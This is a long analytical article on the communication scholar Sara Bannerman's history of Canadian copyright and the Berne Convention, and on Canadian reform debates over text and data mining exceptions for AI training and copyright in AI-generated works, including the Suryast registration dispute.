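# Sara Bannerman on Generative AI and Copyright: Training Data, Authorship and Canadian Reform

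## Bannerman's scholarship on international copyright and access to knowledge

Sara Bannerman, a professor at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, is a Canadian communication scholar who studies how governments, treaties and private companies govern knowledge and culture. She trained in communication, not law. McMaster's profile, *Sara J Bannerman*, lists a music degree from Queen's University and a master's and a doctorate in communication studies from Carleton University. In November 2026 the university still listed her as holder of the Canada Research Chair in Communication Policy and Governance, a federal research post she took up in 2016. Her two books on copyright are histories. She has contributed to the debate over generative AI (software that produces text, images or music after training on large collections of existing works) mainly as a co-signatory. In September 2021 she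 and 13 other scholars submitted a brief, *A Modern Copyright Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, asking Canada to permit the copying that AI training involves and to keep AI-generated works out of copyright.

Copyright lets the author of a book, song, picture or program decide, for a limited time, who may copy it. Exceptions let other people use the work without the owner's permission. Canada's general exception, fair dealing, covers fair uses for purposes listed in the Copyright Act, including research, private study and, since 2012, education. When copyright expires, the work enters the public domain and anyone may use it.

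Copyright law is national, and the main treaty protecting authors' rights across borders is the Berne Convention of 1886, the first broadly multilateral copyright treaty. Its members protect one another's authors as they protect their own. They cannot make this protection depend on formalities such as registration or local printing, and for most works it must last at least for the author's life plus fifty years. Governments last revised the treaty in 1971. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency in Geneva, administers it. Since the 1990s, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, has backed most of the convention's rules with the threat of trade sanctions.

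The Berne Convention makes rights compulsory but leaves most exceptions optional. The right to quote is an important counterexample. Aplin and Bently argue in *Global Mandatory Fair Use* that every member must allow it. A country that wants broader exceptions must satisfy the three-step test, found in Article 9(2) of Berne, in TRIPS and in the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996. An exception must be confined to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. A law that let schools photocopy whole textbooks would probably fail the second step, because publishers normally earn money from textbooks by selling them to schools. The test applies to legislatures rather than readers, so a parliament that drafts a generous exception must be ready to defend it against other governments.

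### A country that imported its books

In *The Struggle for Canadian Copyright* (2013), Bannerman traces Canada's dealings with the international copyright system from 1842 to 1971. Her Carleton dissertation, *Canada and the Berne Convention, 1886-1971*, covers the same subject. Its abstract describes the central tension between Canada's desire to belong to a community of the most powerful nations and its position as a net importer of copyright works with a small creative industry. A country in that position pays out more in royalties than it takes in, so stronger copyright mostly increases what it owes.

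Canada joined the Berne Convention through Britain, which signed for the whole empire in 1886 after Ottawa had sent its consent. No Canadian attended the founding meetings. Canada registered only 574 copyrights in 1886. Its printers were competing with printers in the United States, which did not recognise foreign copyright until 1891. American firms could reprint a British novel without permission and ship it to Canada subject to a 12.5 per cent duty, but Canadian firms could not reprint it at all.

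Parliament had tried to correct this imbalance in 1872. Bannerman recounts the attempt in *Copyright*, a 2010 chapter on the pattern of Canadian reform. The 1872 Act would have let Canadian printers reprint British books under a licence from the Governor General, for a 12.5 per cent fee paid to the British copyright owner. Britain refused assent. British officials did not want Canadian reprints to be cheaper than the editions on sale in Britain, and they feared that the scheme would hurt their chances of a copyright treaty with the United States.

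The Act of 1889, which Parliament passed unanimously, went further. Bannerman sets out its terms in *We Are All Developing Countries*, a 2011 chapter on Canada as a middle power. To obtain Canadian copyright, an owner had to print and publish the work in Canada within one month of its publication elsewhere. An owner who missed this deadline lost Canadian copyright, and a Canadian printer could then seek a compulsory licence, which allows reprinting without the owner's consent, normally for a fee paid to the owner. The printing requirement was a formality of the kind Berne forbade, and contemporaries thought the licensing scheme was incompatible with the treaty too. Parliament therefore asked Britain to withdraw Canada from the Convention.

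John Thompson, the justice minister and from 1892 the prime minister, argued for leaving the Berne Convention. He said the convention closed a market of five million readers for the benefit of foreign copyright holders, and gave Canada only a possible benefit to authors who mostly did not exist yet. He also wrote that in Canada "he who reads must buy", because Canadians were scattered over an area nearly the size of Europe, while European readers lived close together and, especially in Britain, borrowed from libraries.

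Henry Bergne, who had helped negotiate the Convention for Britain, was indignant that a colony with an "infinitesimal" interest in publishing might break up a union of four or five hundred million people. A British committee warned that other colonies would follow. In 1890 Lord Knutsford, the colonial secretary, told the Governor General that withdrawal was unnecessary because the Act that conflicted with the Convention would not receive British approval. Thompson took the dispute to London in November 1894 and died of a heart attack at Windsor Castle on 12 December, and the Act never came into force.

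On the 125th anniversary of Thompson's death, Bannerman wrote on her blog that other countries might have followed if Canada had left the Berne Convention, and that Berne's survival secured the dominance of British, French and German publishers for over a century. British officials did fear a chain of departures, but their fear is weak evidence that one would have happened. Comparison with other countries provides better evidence that Canadian publishing was harmed. *Copyright and Canadian Publishing*, a review of the historian Eli MacLaren's work on the trade, describes how American, Scottish and Irish firms built up capital from unauthorised reprints before moving into original publishing, while imperial and international law barred Canadians from doing the same. The novelist William Kirby told the prime minister in 1885 that Canadian authors had plenty of copyright and that the publishing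 industries needed protection. The licensing scheme aimed to provide work for Canadian printers at least as much as to make books cheaper.

Canada eventually won what its politicians called copyright sovereignty, but the terms left it little to decide. At an imperial conference in 1910, the colonies gained the power to repeal British copyright law on condition that they replaced it with something "substantially identical". A dominion whose law differed could expect to lose recognition for its copyrights across the empire. Canada copied the British statute almost word for word, and its new Act took effect in 1924. Stephens, who writes a blog on copyright, notes that the Act took over the fair dealing exception that Britain had enacted in 1911 for research, private study, criticism, review and newspaper summary.

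After joining the Berne Convention, Canada had more freedom than this beginning suggests. In 1931 Parliament required the societies that license music and other works to register lists of the works they claimed to control. This was arguably a formality that the convention forbade, but by Bannerman's account no major challenge under Berne followed. Canada then declined three revisions in a row. In 1957 a royal commission advised against the 1948 revision, which would have widened performance and retransmission rights and exposed Canada to rulings of the International Court of Justice. Before the 1967 conference, a cabinet committee received a memorandum estimating that as much as 90 per cent of what copyright cost the Canadian public went to protecting foreign works. Canada's delegates to the 1971 conference had instructions not to sign the revision.

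At American insistence, the North American Free Trade Agreement required its parties to comply with the 1971 text of the Berne Convention. Canada changed its law in 1993 and formally acceded to that text in March 1998. The three-step test had entered the convention with the 1967 revision and stayed in the 1971 one, so Canada's long refusal to accede had also kept it from being bound by the test.

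### Why early choices last

Bannerman explains the general drift towards compliance through historical institutionalism, a school of political science that studies how established rules and organisations shape later decisions. Bannerman and Haggart (2015), in *Historical Institutionalism in Communication Studies*, break the method into six steps and recommend it for histories of communication policy and law. Her copyright history relies mainly on two of the school's ideas, path dependency and critical junctures. Path dependency means that an early choice makes every later alternative harder to adopt, because people build careers, habits and other agreements around it. A critical juncture is a rare period in which the choice can be made again.

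The years from 1967 to 1971 look like such a juncture. Newly independent countries, which also imported most of their books, demanded compulsory licences so that they could print foreign works at prices their readers could afford. The 1967 revision collapsed over the issue, and governments feared that either the rich members or the poor ones might leave. Some officials in Ottawa saw an opportunity for Canada. A committee proposed that the treaty define a "developing country" by its trade balance in copyright works instead of its income per head, which would have let Canada qualify. Someone wrote on the file that the idea was "utter nonsense", because Canada had the third-highest income per head in the world. Officials also tried to assemble a bloc of "intermediate" countries, net importers that were not poor, to press for levels of protection that varied by country. Too few joined, and Ottawa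 worried about its relations with the United States, Britain and France. At the 1971 conference the Canadian delegate said that "we are all developing countries", but little came of it.

Bannerman argues that the episode shows the power of categories. The United Nations system classed countries as developed or developing, and Canada sat with the industrialised states in WIPO's Group B. There was no category for a rich country that shared poor countries' interest in cheap books. The norms, expertise and money accumulated by a union that dated from 1886 reinforced these categories.

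The account is convincing about alliances and about leaving the union, but weaker on the substance of the law, where Canada resisted new obligations for some forty years while remaining a member. A government's reluctance to annoy its largest trading partners can also be explained without a theory of institutions, and Bannerman's own archival evidence plainly records that motive. The management scholar Hugh Willmott made a different complaint in 2015, that institutionalism "cannot be critical". Bannerman and McNeil (2024) reply in *Historical institutionalism* that institutionalist studies of communication policy often do attend to power, though they concede that the scholars less often examine their own position.

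### Whose access

The second book, Bannerman's *International Copyright and Access to Knowledge* (2016), moves from one importing country to the whole international copyright system. Access to knowledge is the aim of making copyright leave room for people to read, learn from and reuse works. The movement behind that aim has the same name and formed in the early 2000s out of campaigns over the price of medicines. Bannerman treats access as several problems with separate histories. Development, scientific knowledge, news and translations each have a chapter, and another chapter covers education, libraries and traditional knowledge. The second part of the book covers developing countries, non-governmental organisations and indigenous peoples, and how far the system included them.

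When governments founded the Berne system, articles in scientific journals fell into the public domain by default. Bannerman gives much of the credit to Louis-Joseph Janvier, a Haitian diplomat, doctor and writer who fought for liberal access to science. Later developments narrowed that principle until, by 2016, a student in Kazakhstan could be charged more than $30 to read one paper. Western countries had also tied copyright to learning in their national laws, and Britain's Act of 1710 had "the Encouragement of Learning" in its title. But in Bannerman's reading, the international system restricted what countries could do to encourage education.

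In the third part of the book, on institutions, Canada becomes one case of a wider pattern. Bannerman examines the voting strength that empires gained from their colonies, the clause that let a member bring its colonies into the treaty, and what she calls blocked exit. Countries that might have wanted stronger exceptions entered a union whose rules others had already written.

Her preferred remedy is to give exceptions the international standing that rights have had since 1886. The Marrakesh Treaty of 2013 does this for blind and print-disabled readers by letting organisations make books in accessible formats for them and send the copies across borders. Bannerman pressed Canada to join it. In 2016 she backed an Argentine proposal that a use lawful under an exceptions treaty in one country should not become unlawful when the copy reaches another. A year later she regretted that WIPO's negotiators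 had dropped a research clause she thought especially important. It would have allowed search engines and "automated knowledge discovery tools" to copy works for data mining, which is close to AI training. The clause covered only works the user had obtained lawfully, and it asked for attribution where feasible. It was also limited to not-for-profit scientific research, so it would not have covered a company training a commercial model.

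Bannerman has pointed out that an international treaty meant to guarantee minimum copyright exceptions can end up limiting them. Finland's proposal on course packs, the bundles of readings that universities assemble for students, would have required payment, excluded digital packs and covered only works more than five years old. Canadian universities were already interpreting fair dealing far more generously. By 2020 Bannerman doubted that WIPO could produce an adequate agenda for sustainable development, and concluded that one would have to come from outside the organization.

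Bannerman (2026), in *Middle powers and new copyright coalitions*, returns to the bloc that failed half a century earlier. Prime Minister Mark Carney had called in January for middle powers to form coalitions issue by issue, and Bannerman asks whether Canada might now break with Group B's positions at WIPO and support work on exceptions for libraries and education, or "provisions on AI". She does not specify what those provisions would contain. She also warns that the earlier attempt failed because it lacked preparation and years of institutional support, and that new coalitions will not necessarily produce a fairer system.

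Other scholars have mostly praised the research, though in endorsements that publishers chose. David Vaver, a professor of intellectual property law, called the first book "richly researched", and on the publisher's page for Bannerman (2016) the legal scholar Peter Yu credits the second with documenting an erosion of access. Scholars disagree about how courts may use the history. In July 2012 the Supreme Court of Canada decided five copyright cases together and put users' rights on a similar footing to authors' rights. Ysolde Gendreau, a law professor in Montreal, objected that the Copyright Act states no such purpose and that the Court had supplied its own. Myra Tawfik, of the University of Windsor, thought the judges had understood a distinctively Canadian story. Both cited Bannerman's first book. Bannerman sided with Tawfik because concern for affordable and accessible books runs through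 Canadian copyright history. That is true, but the Acts of 1872 and 1889, which expressed this concern most clearly, never became law, and the statute that did was copied from a British one. The history is therefore good evidence of what Canadian politicians wanted but weaker evidence of what the present Act means.

Bannerman's scholarship suggests two questions to ask about any new copyright rule: who gains access, and who sets the terms. The 1889 licence would have served printers directly and readers only through lower prices. A right to mine texts by computer could likewise serve university researchers, or companies that sell what their systems produce, depending on how Parliament words it. Parliament can write the exception, but the exception must now meet a test that Canada avoided for a quarter of a century and then accepted as part of a trade agreement.

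## Whether training on copyrighted works should need permission

In July 2021 Canada's industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked the public whether copyright law was adequate for artificial intelligence and everyday devices that run on software. The first new situation in ISED's *Consultation on a Modern Copyright Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) was the use of copyrighted works to train AI. Policymakers call this text and data mining (TDM), which means copying and analysing many works by computer to find patterns. TDM includes training a language model as well as counting how often newspapers mention inflation.

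In 2019, a parliamentary committee recommended an exception for "informational analysis" after hearing very few objections, but the government did not act on it. By 2021, the creative industries uniformly opposed such an exception, according to Craig's *Canada's Changing AI-Copyright Policy Discourse* (2024).

The brief that Bannerman signed is dated 26 September 2021, nine days after the consultation officially closed. According to Windsor Law, Carys Craig of Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto led the brief, and Pascale Chapdelaine led a companion brief on software-enabled devices. Bannerman was the only one of the 14 signatories who did not work in law. *A Modern Copyright Framework for Artificial Intelligence* lists her under McMaster's communication department.

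Bannerman signed Craig, Amani and colleagues' *Joint Submission by 14 Scholars to the Government of Canada* in 2021. Its introduction presents the recommendations as the "shared opinion" of the signatories, so she endorsed them. Her signature does not show which arguments she wrote, if any, or which recommendations mattered most to her. Craig has since developed the case alone, in a reply to the 2023 consultation, in articles and in testimony to Parliament. Bannerman has not signed those later arguments, so they can't be assumed to be her views.

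### One novel under present law

Suppose a company in Toronto buys an e-book of a recent novel and uses it, with thousands of other books, to train a writing assistant that it sells by subscription. The company first copies the file to its servers, strips out the formatting and stores the text in a corpus, which it may keep for years and reuse for later models. Training makes further copies that last only moments. Software splits the novel into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number), loads a stretch of them into memory and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The software then compares the predictions with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The company keeps the parameters after training. They do not normally hold the novel as readable text, although researchers have induced some models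 to reproduce long passages from books in their training data.

Section 3(1) of the Copyright Act gives the owner the sole right to reproduce a work or any substantial part of it. On an ordinary reading, a file containing a novel in a training corpus is a reproduction of the whole work, so the AI company needs either permission or an exception. Two exceptions might help, but Mondaq's *Canadian Copyright Consultation on Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's commentary from August 2021, called the reach of both uncertain.

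Fair dealing covers only the purposes listed in the Act, so the company would have to argue that training is "research" under section 29. The leading case is *CCH v Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), in which legal publishers sued a Toronto law library for photocopying cases and articles for lawyers. The Supreme Court of Canada sided with the library and interpreted "research" broadly enough to include research that lawyers do for profit. "Research" describes an engineer's experiments better than the production of a commercial model, but after *CCH* the profit motive alone would not disqualify training.

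The company must then show that its dealing was fair. *CCH* gives six factors: the purpose, character and amount of the dealing, the alternatives to it, the nature of the work, and the effect of the dealing on the work. The commercial purpose counts against the company. The character of the dealing is mixed, because the company shows its copy to nobody but does not destroy it after use. The company also copied the entire novel. The Court accepted that a researcher may need to copy a whole article, and a model trained on only a few pages would learn less, but copying everything is still harder to defend than copying an extract.

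The company's alternative is to train on public domain books, but its assistant would then write in a dated style. *CCH* held that the availability of a licence is irrelevant, because owners could otherwise defeat fair dealing by offering to sell permission. The nature of the work, a published novel, matters little here. As for the effect on the market, the stored file replaces no sale beyond the one copy the company bought, but the assistant's output might compete with novels, and no Canadian precedent from the photocopying era establishes how a judge should weigh that competition.

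Section 30.71, the exception for temporary copies, helps less. It covers a copy that is an essential part of a technological process, exists only for the duration of that process, and serves only to facilitate a use that does not infringe. The tokens in memory might qualify, but the corpus would not, because the company keeps it. Whether the use infringes is also the point in dispute. The company therefore has a respectable defence but could still lose.

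### The scholars' argument

The signatories wanted to remove that doubt. Prieur's *Canadian IP Scholars Submit their Recommendations to the Federal Government on AI* summarises their reasoning, which began with *Théberge*, a 2002 case about transferring posters onto canvas. In that case, the Supreme Court described copyright as a balance between the public interest in spreading works and a just reward for the creator. Most participants in the debate accept this description, but it resolves little of their disagreement. Access Copyright, the agency that licenses copying for writers and publishers, appealed to the same balance in its response to ISED's *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which opened in 2023. It said that Canada's many exceptions had already tipped the balance against creators.

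The scholars used the principle of technological neutrality to define the balance further. Under this principle, the balance should stay the same when technology changes. They relied on *Entertainment Software Association v SOCAN* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that downloading a video game should not trigger an extra music royalty that buying the boxed game would not. The Canadian Federation of Library Associations takes the principle further in its reply to the 2023 consultation, reasoning that training copies do not engage the copyright owner's exclusive rights at all (CFLA, 2025).

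The difficulty is choosing what to compare training with. A person who learns to write dialogue by reading a novel makes no copy, but a scholar who photocopies a whole novel to count its adjectives does, and has to rely on fair dealing. Training resembles the photocopying more closely, so neutrality supports giving the company the same defence as the scholar, but not obviously more. The Supreme Court also limited the principle in 2015, in a dispute between the CBC and the licensing society SODRAC over copies that broadcasters make while preparing programs. The majority held that neutrality could not override the words of the Act and that these incidental copies were reproductions. The libraries' broader position is hard to reconcile with that judgment.

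The scholars also argued that TDM serves the public through scholarship, commercial research, education and journalism. The best example is in the *Brief to the Government of Canada* (2021) by CFLA and the Canadian Association of Research Libraries (CARL). A Canadian-led team had to retract an accepted paper on vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19 because it had no licence to mine the database of news articles it had studied. In the United States, by contrast, the HathiTrust Research Center lets scholars analyse 16.7 million items by computer, including works still in copyright.

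There is also some statistical evidence, but it is limited. In a separate 2021 submission, Flynn, Guibault and colleagues, including Craig, reported that researchers publish more citable work in countries with more open exceptions, but they called the studies behind this finding preliminary. Three of them, Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé, had earlier compared the share of academic papers that used data mining in different countries and found that it was lower where researchers needed the owner's express consent. However, countries differ in much besides copyright, and a count of academic papers cannot show what an exception for commercial training would add.

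Finally, the scholars argued that the law was too uncertain to leave unchanged. The Supreme Court had held in 2004 that internet providers were not liable for the temporary "cache" copies they made to speed up traffic, but the scholars doubted that judges would treat mining the same way. Their caution was justified, because that case concerned the right to communicate a work to the public, while training involves the right to reproduce it.

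It is unclear whether uncertainty does much damage. On investment, Government of Canada (2023) reports only that some companies and scholars think it "may chill" AI development in the country. ACT, a trade association of small software companies, told the same consultation that judges should apply fair dealing case by case and that Parliament should wait for proof of a systemic problem. The retracted paper is better evidence of harm than anything the AI industry has offered, but it concerns academic research.

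### The exception they proposed

Craig, Amani and colleagues (2022) made two proposals on training in *A Modern Copyright Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the posted version of the brief. First, they proposed adding "such as" to section 29, so that its purposes become examples instead of a closed list, and naming text and data mining (TDM) among them. Second, they proposed a specific exception confirming that using a work for TDM does not infringe copyright. Anyone could rely on the exception, for commercial or non-commercial purposes. Users could keep and share their copies, and contracts could not override this right.

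Under the amended section 29, the Toronto company would no longer have to call its training "research", but a judge would still weigh the six factors. Under the specific exception, the judge would not need to weigh them. The company could copy the novel, keep the corpus for its next model and pass a copy to another developer for mining, even if the e-book's terms of sale forbade mining. The novelist would earn the royalty on one e-book. If the assistant later reproduced a chapter for a customer, the copyright owner could probably still sue, because that is not analysis.

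A digital lock on the e-book might still stop the company, so CFLA and CARL asked for a right to break such locks for any non-infringing purpose. The scholars' list of features includes no requirement that the user obtained the work lawfully, so a company that took the novel from a pirate site might claim the exception too. Other supporters of commercial mining, including the Washington think tank ITIF (2021), insisted on that requirement.

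The closest foreign models include safeguards for copyright owners. CFLA's *Statement on Text and Data Mining Research* (2025) cites Japan and Singapore, which both allow commercial mining and do not let contracts forbid it. But Singapore requires lawful access, and Japan's exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. The European Union lets owners opt out of commercial mining.

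The brief also goes well beyond the draft treaty clause on research whose loss Bannerman regretted in 2017. Her view may have broadened by 2021, but it is just as likely that she accepted a narrow clause in a treaty, where many governments must agree, and wanted more from Canada's own law.

### The owners' objections

Access Copyright told the 2023 consultation that training reproduces whole works, that fair dealing does not cover it, and that Parliament should add no exception. Its main concern was lost income. It said that its affiliates had lost $200 million in royalties since Parliament added education to fair dealing in 2012, and that many publishers had stopped producing for schools. It also noted that the American agency Copyright Clearance Center and the journal publisher Elsevier already sold licences for text and data mining (TDM), and that newspapers licensed their articles to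 media-monitoring firms. In May 2026, Access Copyright and Copibec's *Written Submission for the Pre-Budget Consultations* (2026) again opposed a TDM exception, as French-language publishers had in ANEL's *Promote a fair, safe and ethical AI ecosystem in Canada* (2025).

The $200 million shows that an exception can shrink an existing market, but it is weaker evidence about mining, where the market was still "emerging" by Access Copyright's own account. The argument is also circular, because owners lose licence fees only if the law entitles them to charge, and in *CCH* the Supreme Court did not accept that the existence of a licence settles what is fair. In *The AI-Copyright Trap* (2025), Craig calls the underlying mistake "if value, then right", the belief that someone must own every valuable use of a work.

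That reply works in a Canadian court but is weaker against the three-step test in the copyright treaties. The Association of Canadian Publishers, which represents 115 independent English-language publishers, argued in its *Consultation on a Modern Copyright Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a blanket text and data mining exception would fail the test. A World Trade Organization panel held in 2000 that the "normal exploitation" the test protects includes ways of earning money that are already important or likely to become so. Every new training licence therefore strengthens the publishers' objection. An exception confined to research, or one with Japan's proviso, would be much easier to defend than the one the scholars proposed.

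Craig also argues, more ambitiously, that training does not use what copyright protects. On this view, a machine is not an audience for a novel, and training turns the novel's "meaning" into "math" by extracting statistical patterns that nobody owns. Craig (2026), in *Addressing Opportunities, Risks, and Regulation of AI in Canada's Strategic Industries*, told a Commons committee that a system in training "does not memorize or reproduce the works it processes". This is wrong as a general statement, since some models have memorised long passages, though Geist, in *Canadian Copyright in the Age of Generative AI*, considers infringing output very rare.

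The argument also fits poorly with the wording of the Act. Section 3 covers reproducing a work, and a file that no human ever opens is still a copy. The model also learns from the order of the novelist's words, which copyright does protect. Law360's *Feds release report on stakeholder concerns regarding copyright and generative AI policies* found only "a smaller group" in the government's summary of the 2023 consultation taking the view that mining falls outside copyright. Craig does not need to win this point, and has always made the better argument, in the alternative, that training would usually be fair dealing.

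### From mining to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months after the scholars submitted their brief. They already knew that software could write, since half of their brief concerned AI-generated works, but the familiar examples of text and data mining in 2021 were studies that produced findings about texts. A writing assistant produces more texts, and people may buy them instead of the novels it was trained on. In January 2024, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA, 2024) observed that the "text" and "data" in question are human-made works of art, and worried about artists' livelihoods as well as their copyrights.

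Competition of this kind is not normally a copyright injury. A novelist who learned from Alice Munro owes her nothing, even if some of Munro's readers switch to the novelist's books. Unlike an AI developer, though, the novelist did not need to copy Munro's collected stories onto a server and cannot produce a thousand books in a week. The 2021 arguments leave open the policy question of whether scale should matter. In January 2024, Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called a TDM exception "long overdue" but thought it premature to legislate on copyrighted works inside large language models while courts were still hearing the first cases. His position fits the evidence better than the brief's single exception for everyone, though it would leave the Toronto company as uncertain as before.

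Craig rejects a licensing rule mainly because only the richest companies could afford the quantities of text that training needs. Universities, non-profits and start-ups would drop out, and the largest firms would gain further ground. Creators, in Craig's view, would see little of the money. *The AI-Copyright Trap* describes two other ways of making the same mistake besides "if value, then right": treating every unauthorised copy as a wrong in itself, and invoking the starving artist in support of rights that mostly enrich publishers and platforms.

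Access Copyright also fears concentration, but it blames the exception. It says that without licences, large AI systems would be the "sole beneficiaries" of the works they take in. Some critics of the technology industry agree. Craig discusses at length Kate Crawford's view that private companies building training sets are capturing what used to be a commons. Craig accepts much of that critique but disputes that stronger copyright is the remedy, arguing that it would enclose the same commons for different owners.

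Both sides are partly right, because developers need more than books. A firm that can pay for data centres can probably pay for licences too, so free access to text saves it money but doesn't determine whether it can compete. For a university group that wants to mine 50,000 novels, getting permission may be the only obstacle. Such a group would also gain the most from a right to keep and share copies, since a library could build one corpus for everyone. But the same right would let companies trade entire libraries among themselves, which is what publishers have most reason to fear. Access Copyright demands that developers disclose the works they train on. Disclosure would not require licensing, so Parliament could make it a condition of a copyright exception.

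Bannerman's books have only indirect implications for whether training should need permission. They are mostly about people's ability to obtain and read works, which a mining exception does not improve. The student in Kazakhstan would still have to pay for the paper that a company's software had analysed for free. Her history of Canadian copyright, however, gives some support to letting Canadians mine foreign works without sending more royalties abroad. Her attention to who writes the rules would also justify stricter requirements for a multinational developer than for a university library, but the exception she endorsed in 2021 was meant to apply to both on the same terms.

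## Whether AI-generated works should have copyright

Suppose the Toronto company's assistant, trained on the novel and thousands of other books, writes a short story from a one-sentence request. In their 2021 brief, Craig and colleagues recommended that works generated by AI stay in the public domain, so the company would have no copyright in the story. They also recommended letting developers train AI on books without permission.

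### Skill, judgment and a human author

Canadian copyright arises without registration, but only in an "original" work. The Supreme Court set the test for originality in *CCH*, which also widened fair dealing. The legal publishers in that case claimed copyright in their headnotes, the summaries that editors write at the top of reported judgments, and the Court agreed. It held that requiring only hard work ("sweat of the brow") set the standard too low and that requiring creativity set it too high.

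The Court required an author to exercise skill and judgment. Skill means using knowledge, developed aptitude or practised ability to produce the work. Judgment means using discernment, or forming an opinion by "comparing different possible options". Their use must be more than mechanical, so changing the font of someone else's text would not create a new work.

The Act does not define "author", and the Canadian Bar Association's *Framing AI* accepts that the Act does not explicitly require a human author. Lawyers infer the requirement from provisions that depend on an author's date of death, nationality or reputation, none of which a program has. *AI and Copyright in Canada* (Horbal, Zener and Winegust, 2021) points out that copyright lasts for the author's life plus a fixed period. Under section 5, copyright can depend on whether the author was a citizen, subject or resident of a treaty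 country. Authors also hold moral rights, which protect their reputation and which they cannot transfer.

CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, also relies on a 2018 Federal Court of Appeal judgment. Its *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Applicant* quotes the judgment's remark that expression "invariably is the product of a human mind" as confirmation that only humans can be authors. This overstates the precedent, because the case concerned a rival edition of an electrical code and the judges did not have to decide whether software could be an author. The provisions on citizenship and the author's life are better evidence.

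### What the scholars asked Parliament to do

The government's 2021 consultation paper offered three approaches, which the law firm McMillan summarised. Parliament could treat the person who arranged for a work to be made as its author, require human participation, or create a new set of rights for AI-generated works. The scholars chose human participation.

The scholars asked Parliament to state in section 2, the Act's definitions section, that an author is a natural person. This would stop anyone from naming software as an author, but a court might still credit the machine's work to the human most closely involved, such as the programmer. They therefore also wanted Parliament to specify in section 5 that copyright does not subsist in a work created without a human author. They presented both changes as confirming existing law.

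They also warned against new "neighbouring" or sui generis rights, which are rights outside ordinary copyright that Parliament designs for one kind of product. Canada already gives such a right to the maker of a sound recording, who may be a company and does not have to show originality. A similar right in AI outputs would give them most of the protection that the authorship rule denies them.

The scholars' plan leaves a gap for recordings, because the amendment covers only "works" and the Act treats recordings separately. An AI-generated country song topped a Billboard sales chart in November 2025, according to Lenczner Slaght's *2025 Snapshot Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the proposed section 5, the melody and lyrics of a song composed entirely by software would be free to use, but the company that arranged the recording could probably still claim rights in the recording.

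The case for human authorship starts with incentives. In CBA National's *Creativity in the age of AI* (2021), Craig asked what process of authorship copyright is meant to encourage. CIPPIC answers that copyright rewards people for effort they might not otherwise make, while software needs no reward. CIPPIC also quotes a more philosophical argument by Craig and the legal scholar Ian Kerr, that authorship is a "dialogic and communicative act", which makes the idea of an AI author a "category mistake". Craig's chapter *AI and Copyright* concludes that autonomously generated outputs "rightly" belong in the public domain. These arguments support the brief's recommendations, but Bannerman did not sign them.

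The philosophical argument proves less than it is meant to, since copyright also protects plenty of dull material, such as instruction manuals, that expresses little of the writer's self. The effect on the public domain is a better reason to deny copyright to AI-generated works. A company can generate a million pictures without hiring an illustrator. If each picture had copyright, human illustrators would face a growing stock of images that someone might accuse them of copying.

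### A lighthouse, a rewritten draft and Suryast

If a customer asks an image generator for a watercolour of a lighthouse in a storm, the customer supplies an idea and the software determines the composition, colours and apparent brushstrokes. Copyright protects only the expression of ideas, so the picture would be in the public domain under the scholars' rule and very probably under present law.

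The answer is less obvious if the customer generates 200 pictures and keeps one. Comparing options is part of judgment as defined in *CCH*, but the customer is comparing finished pictures. A magazine editor does the same when buying a photograph, and doesn't become its author by choosing it. However, in 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI image whose user had chosen and adjusted a long list of prompts and settings. A Canadian judge might do the same where detailed instructions visibly controlled the result, and the scholars' amendments would not prevent it.

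Suppose a journalist has an AI assistant draft an article, then reorganises it, replaces most of the sentences and adds original reporting. The article has a human author, so section 5 would not exclude it, but the journalist may not be able to protect all of it. In *Cinar v Robinson* (2013), a dispute over a children's television series, the Supreme Court measured copying by how much of the author's skill and judgment the copier had taken. A rival would therefore infringe by reprinting the rewritten sections, but probably not by reprinting three paragraphs that the journalist had left untouched.

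The Screen Composers Guild of Canada (2021) suggested a similar approach for music, which would consider who made the underlying creative decisions and follow existing practice for songs that contain samples. The CCLA would distinguish works made only by AI from human works made with its help, and protect the assisted works if a person had shown "sweat of the brow" and a "modicum of creativity". The distinction is sensible, but those phrases come from the two tests that *CCH* rejected. Whatever the test, the journalist may struggle to prove who wrote which sentence. Lawyers interviewed in *AI-generated content and intellectual property protection in Canada* (Wilbur, 2026) warned that people who rely too heavily on AI for code or creative work risk losing protection.

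The image Suryast is a harder case. Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer in New Delhi, made it by giving an AI program called RAGHAV a photograph he had taken of a sunset, a copy of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and a number setting how strongly to apply the painting's style. RAGHAV then redrew the sunset in that style. On 1 December 2021 the Canadian Intellectual Property Office registered copyright in the image, with Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors.

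Commentators abroad have cited the registration as evidence that Canada recognises AI authors. It is very poor evidence, because the office issues certificates automatically without looking at the work. The certificate does have some legal effect, since a court will presume that the copyright exists and that the registered owner holds it until someone proves otherwise. The United States refused to register the image. India registered it and later issued a notice of withdrawal.

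In July 2024, CIPPIC asked the Federal Court to remove or correct the Canadian entry. It argues that Sahni contributed only ideas and that RAGHAV, which merely computes, cannot exercise skill or judgment. In the *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Respondent*, Sahni's lawyers at Deeth Williams Wall respond that he framed the photograph with sky filling its upper two thirds, and chose the painting for its brushstrokes and its resemblance to the scene. They also argue that artists may leave much to chance, as Jackson Pollock did when he threw paint, and that Parliament, not a court, should decide whether AI can be an author.

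CIPPIC goes too far in saying that Sahni contributed only ideas, because his photograph is expression and he owns the copyright in it. Even if the Court put Suryast in the public domain, anyone who copied it might also be copying a substantial part of that photograph.

Sahni's claim of co-authorship is even weaker. Under the Act, joint authors' contributions must not be distinct. His lawyers describe RAGHAV's contribution as "distinct and independent", so the claim would fail even if a program could be an author. Sahni would have done better to claim sole authorship of the image and treat RAGHAV as a tool. According to Managing IP's *Weekly take*, he tried this in the United States after an initial objection, but the Copyright Office refused. The column criticized the decision for leaving the threshold of creativity unclear.

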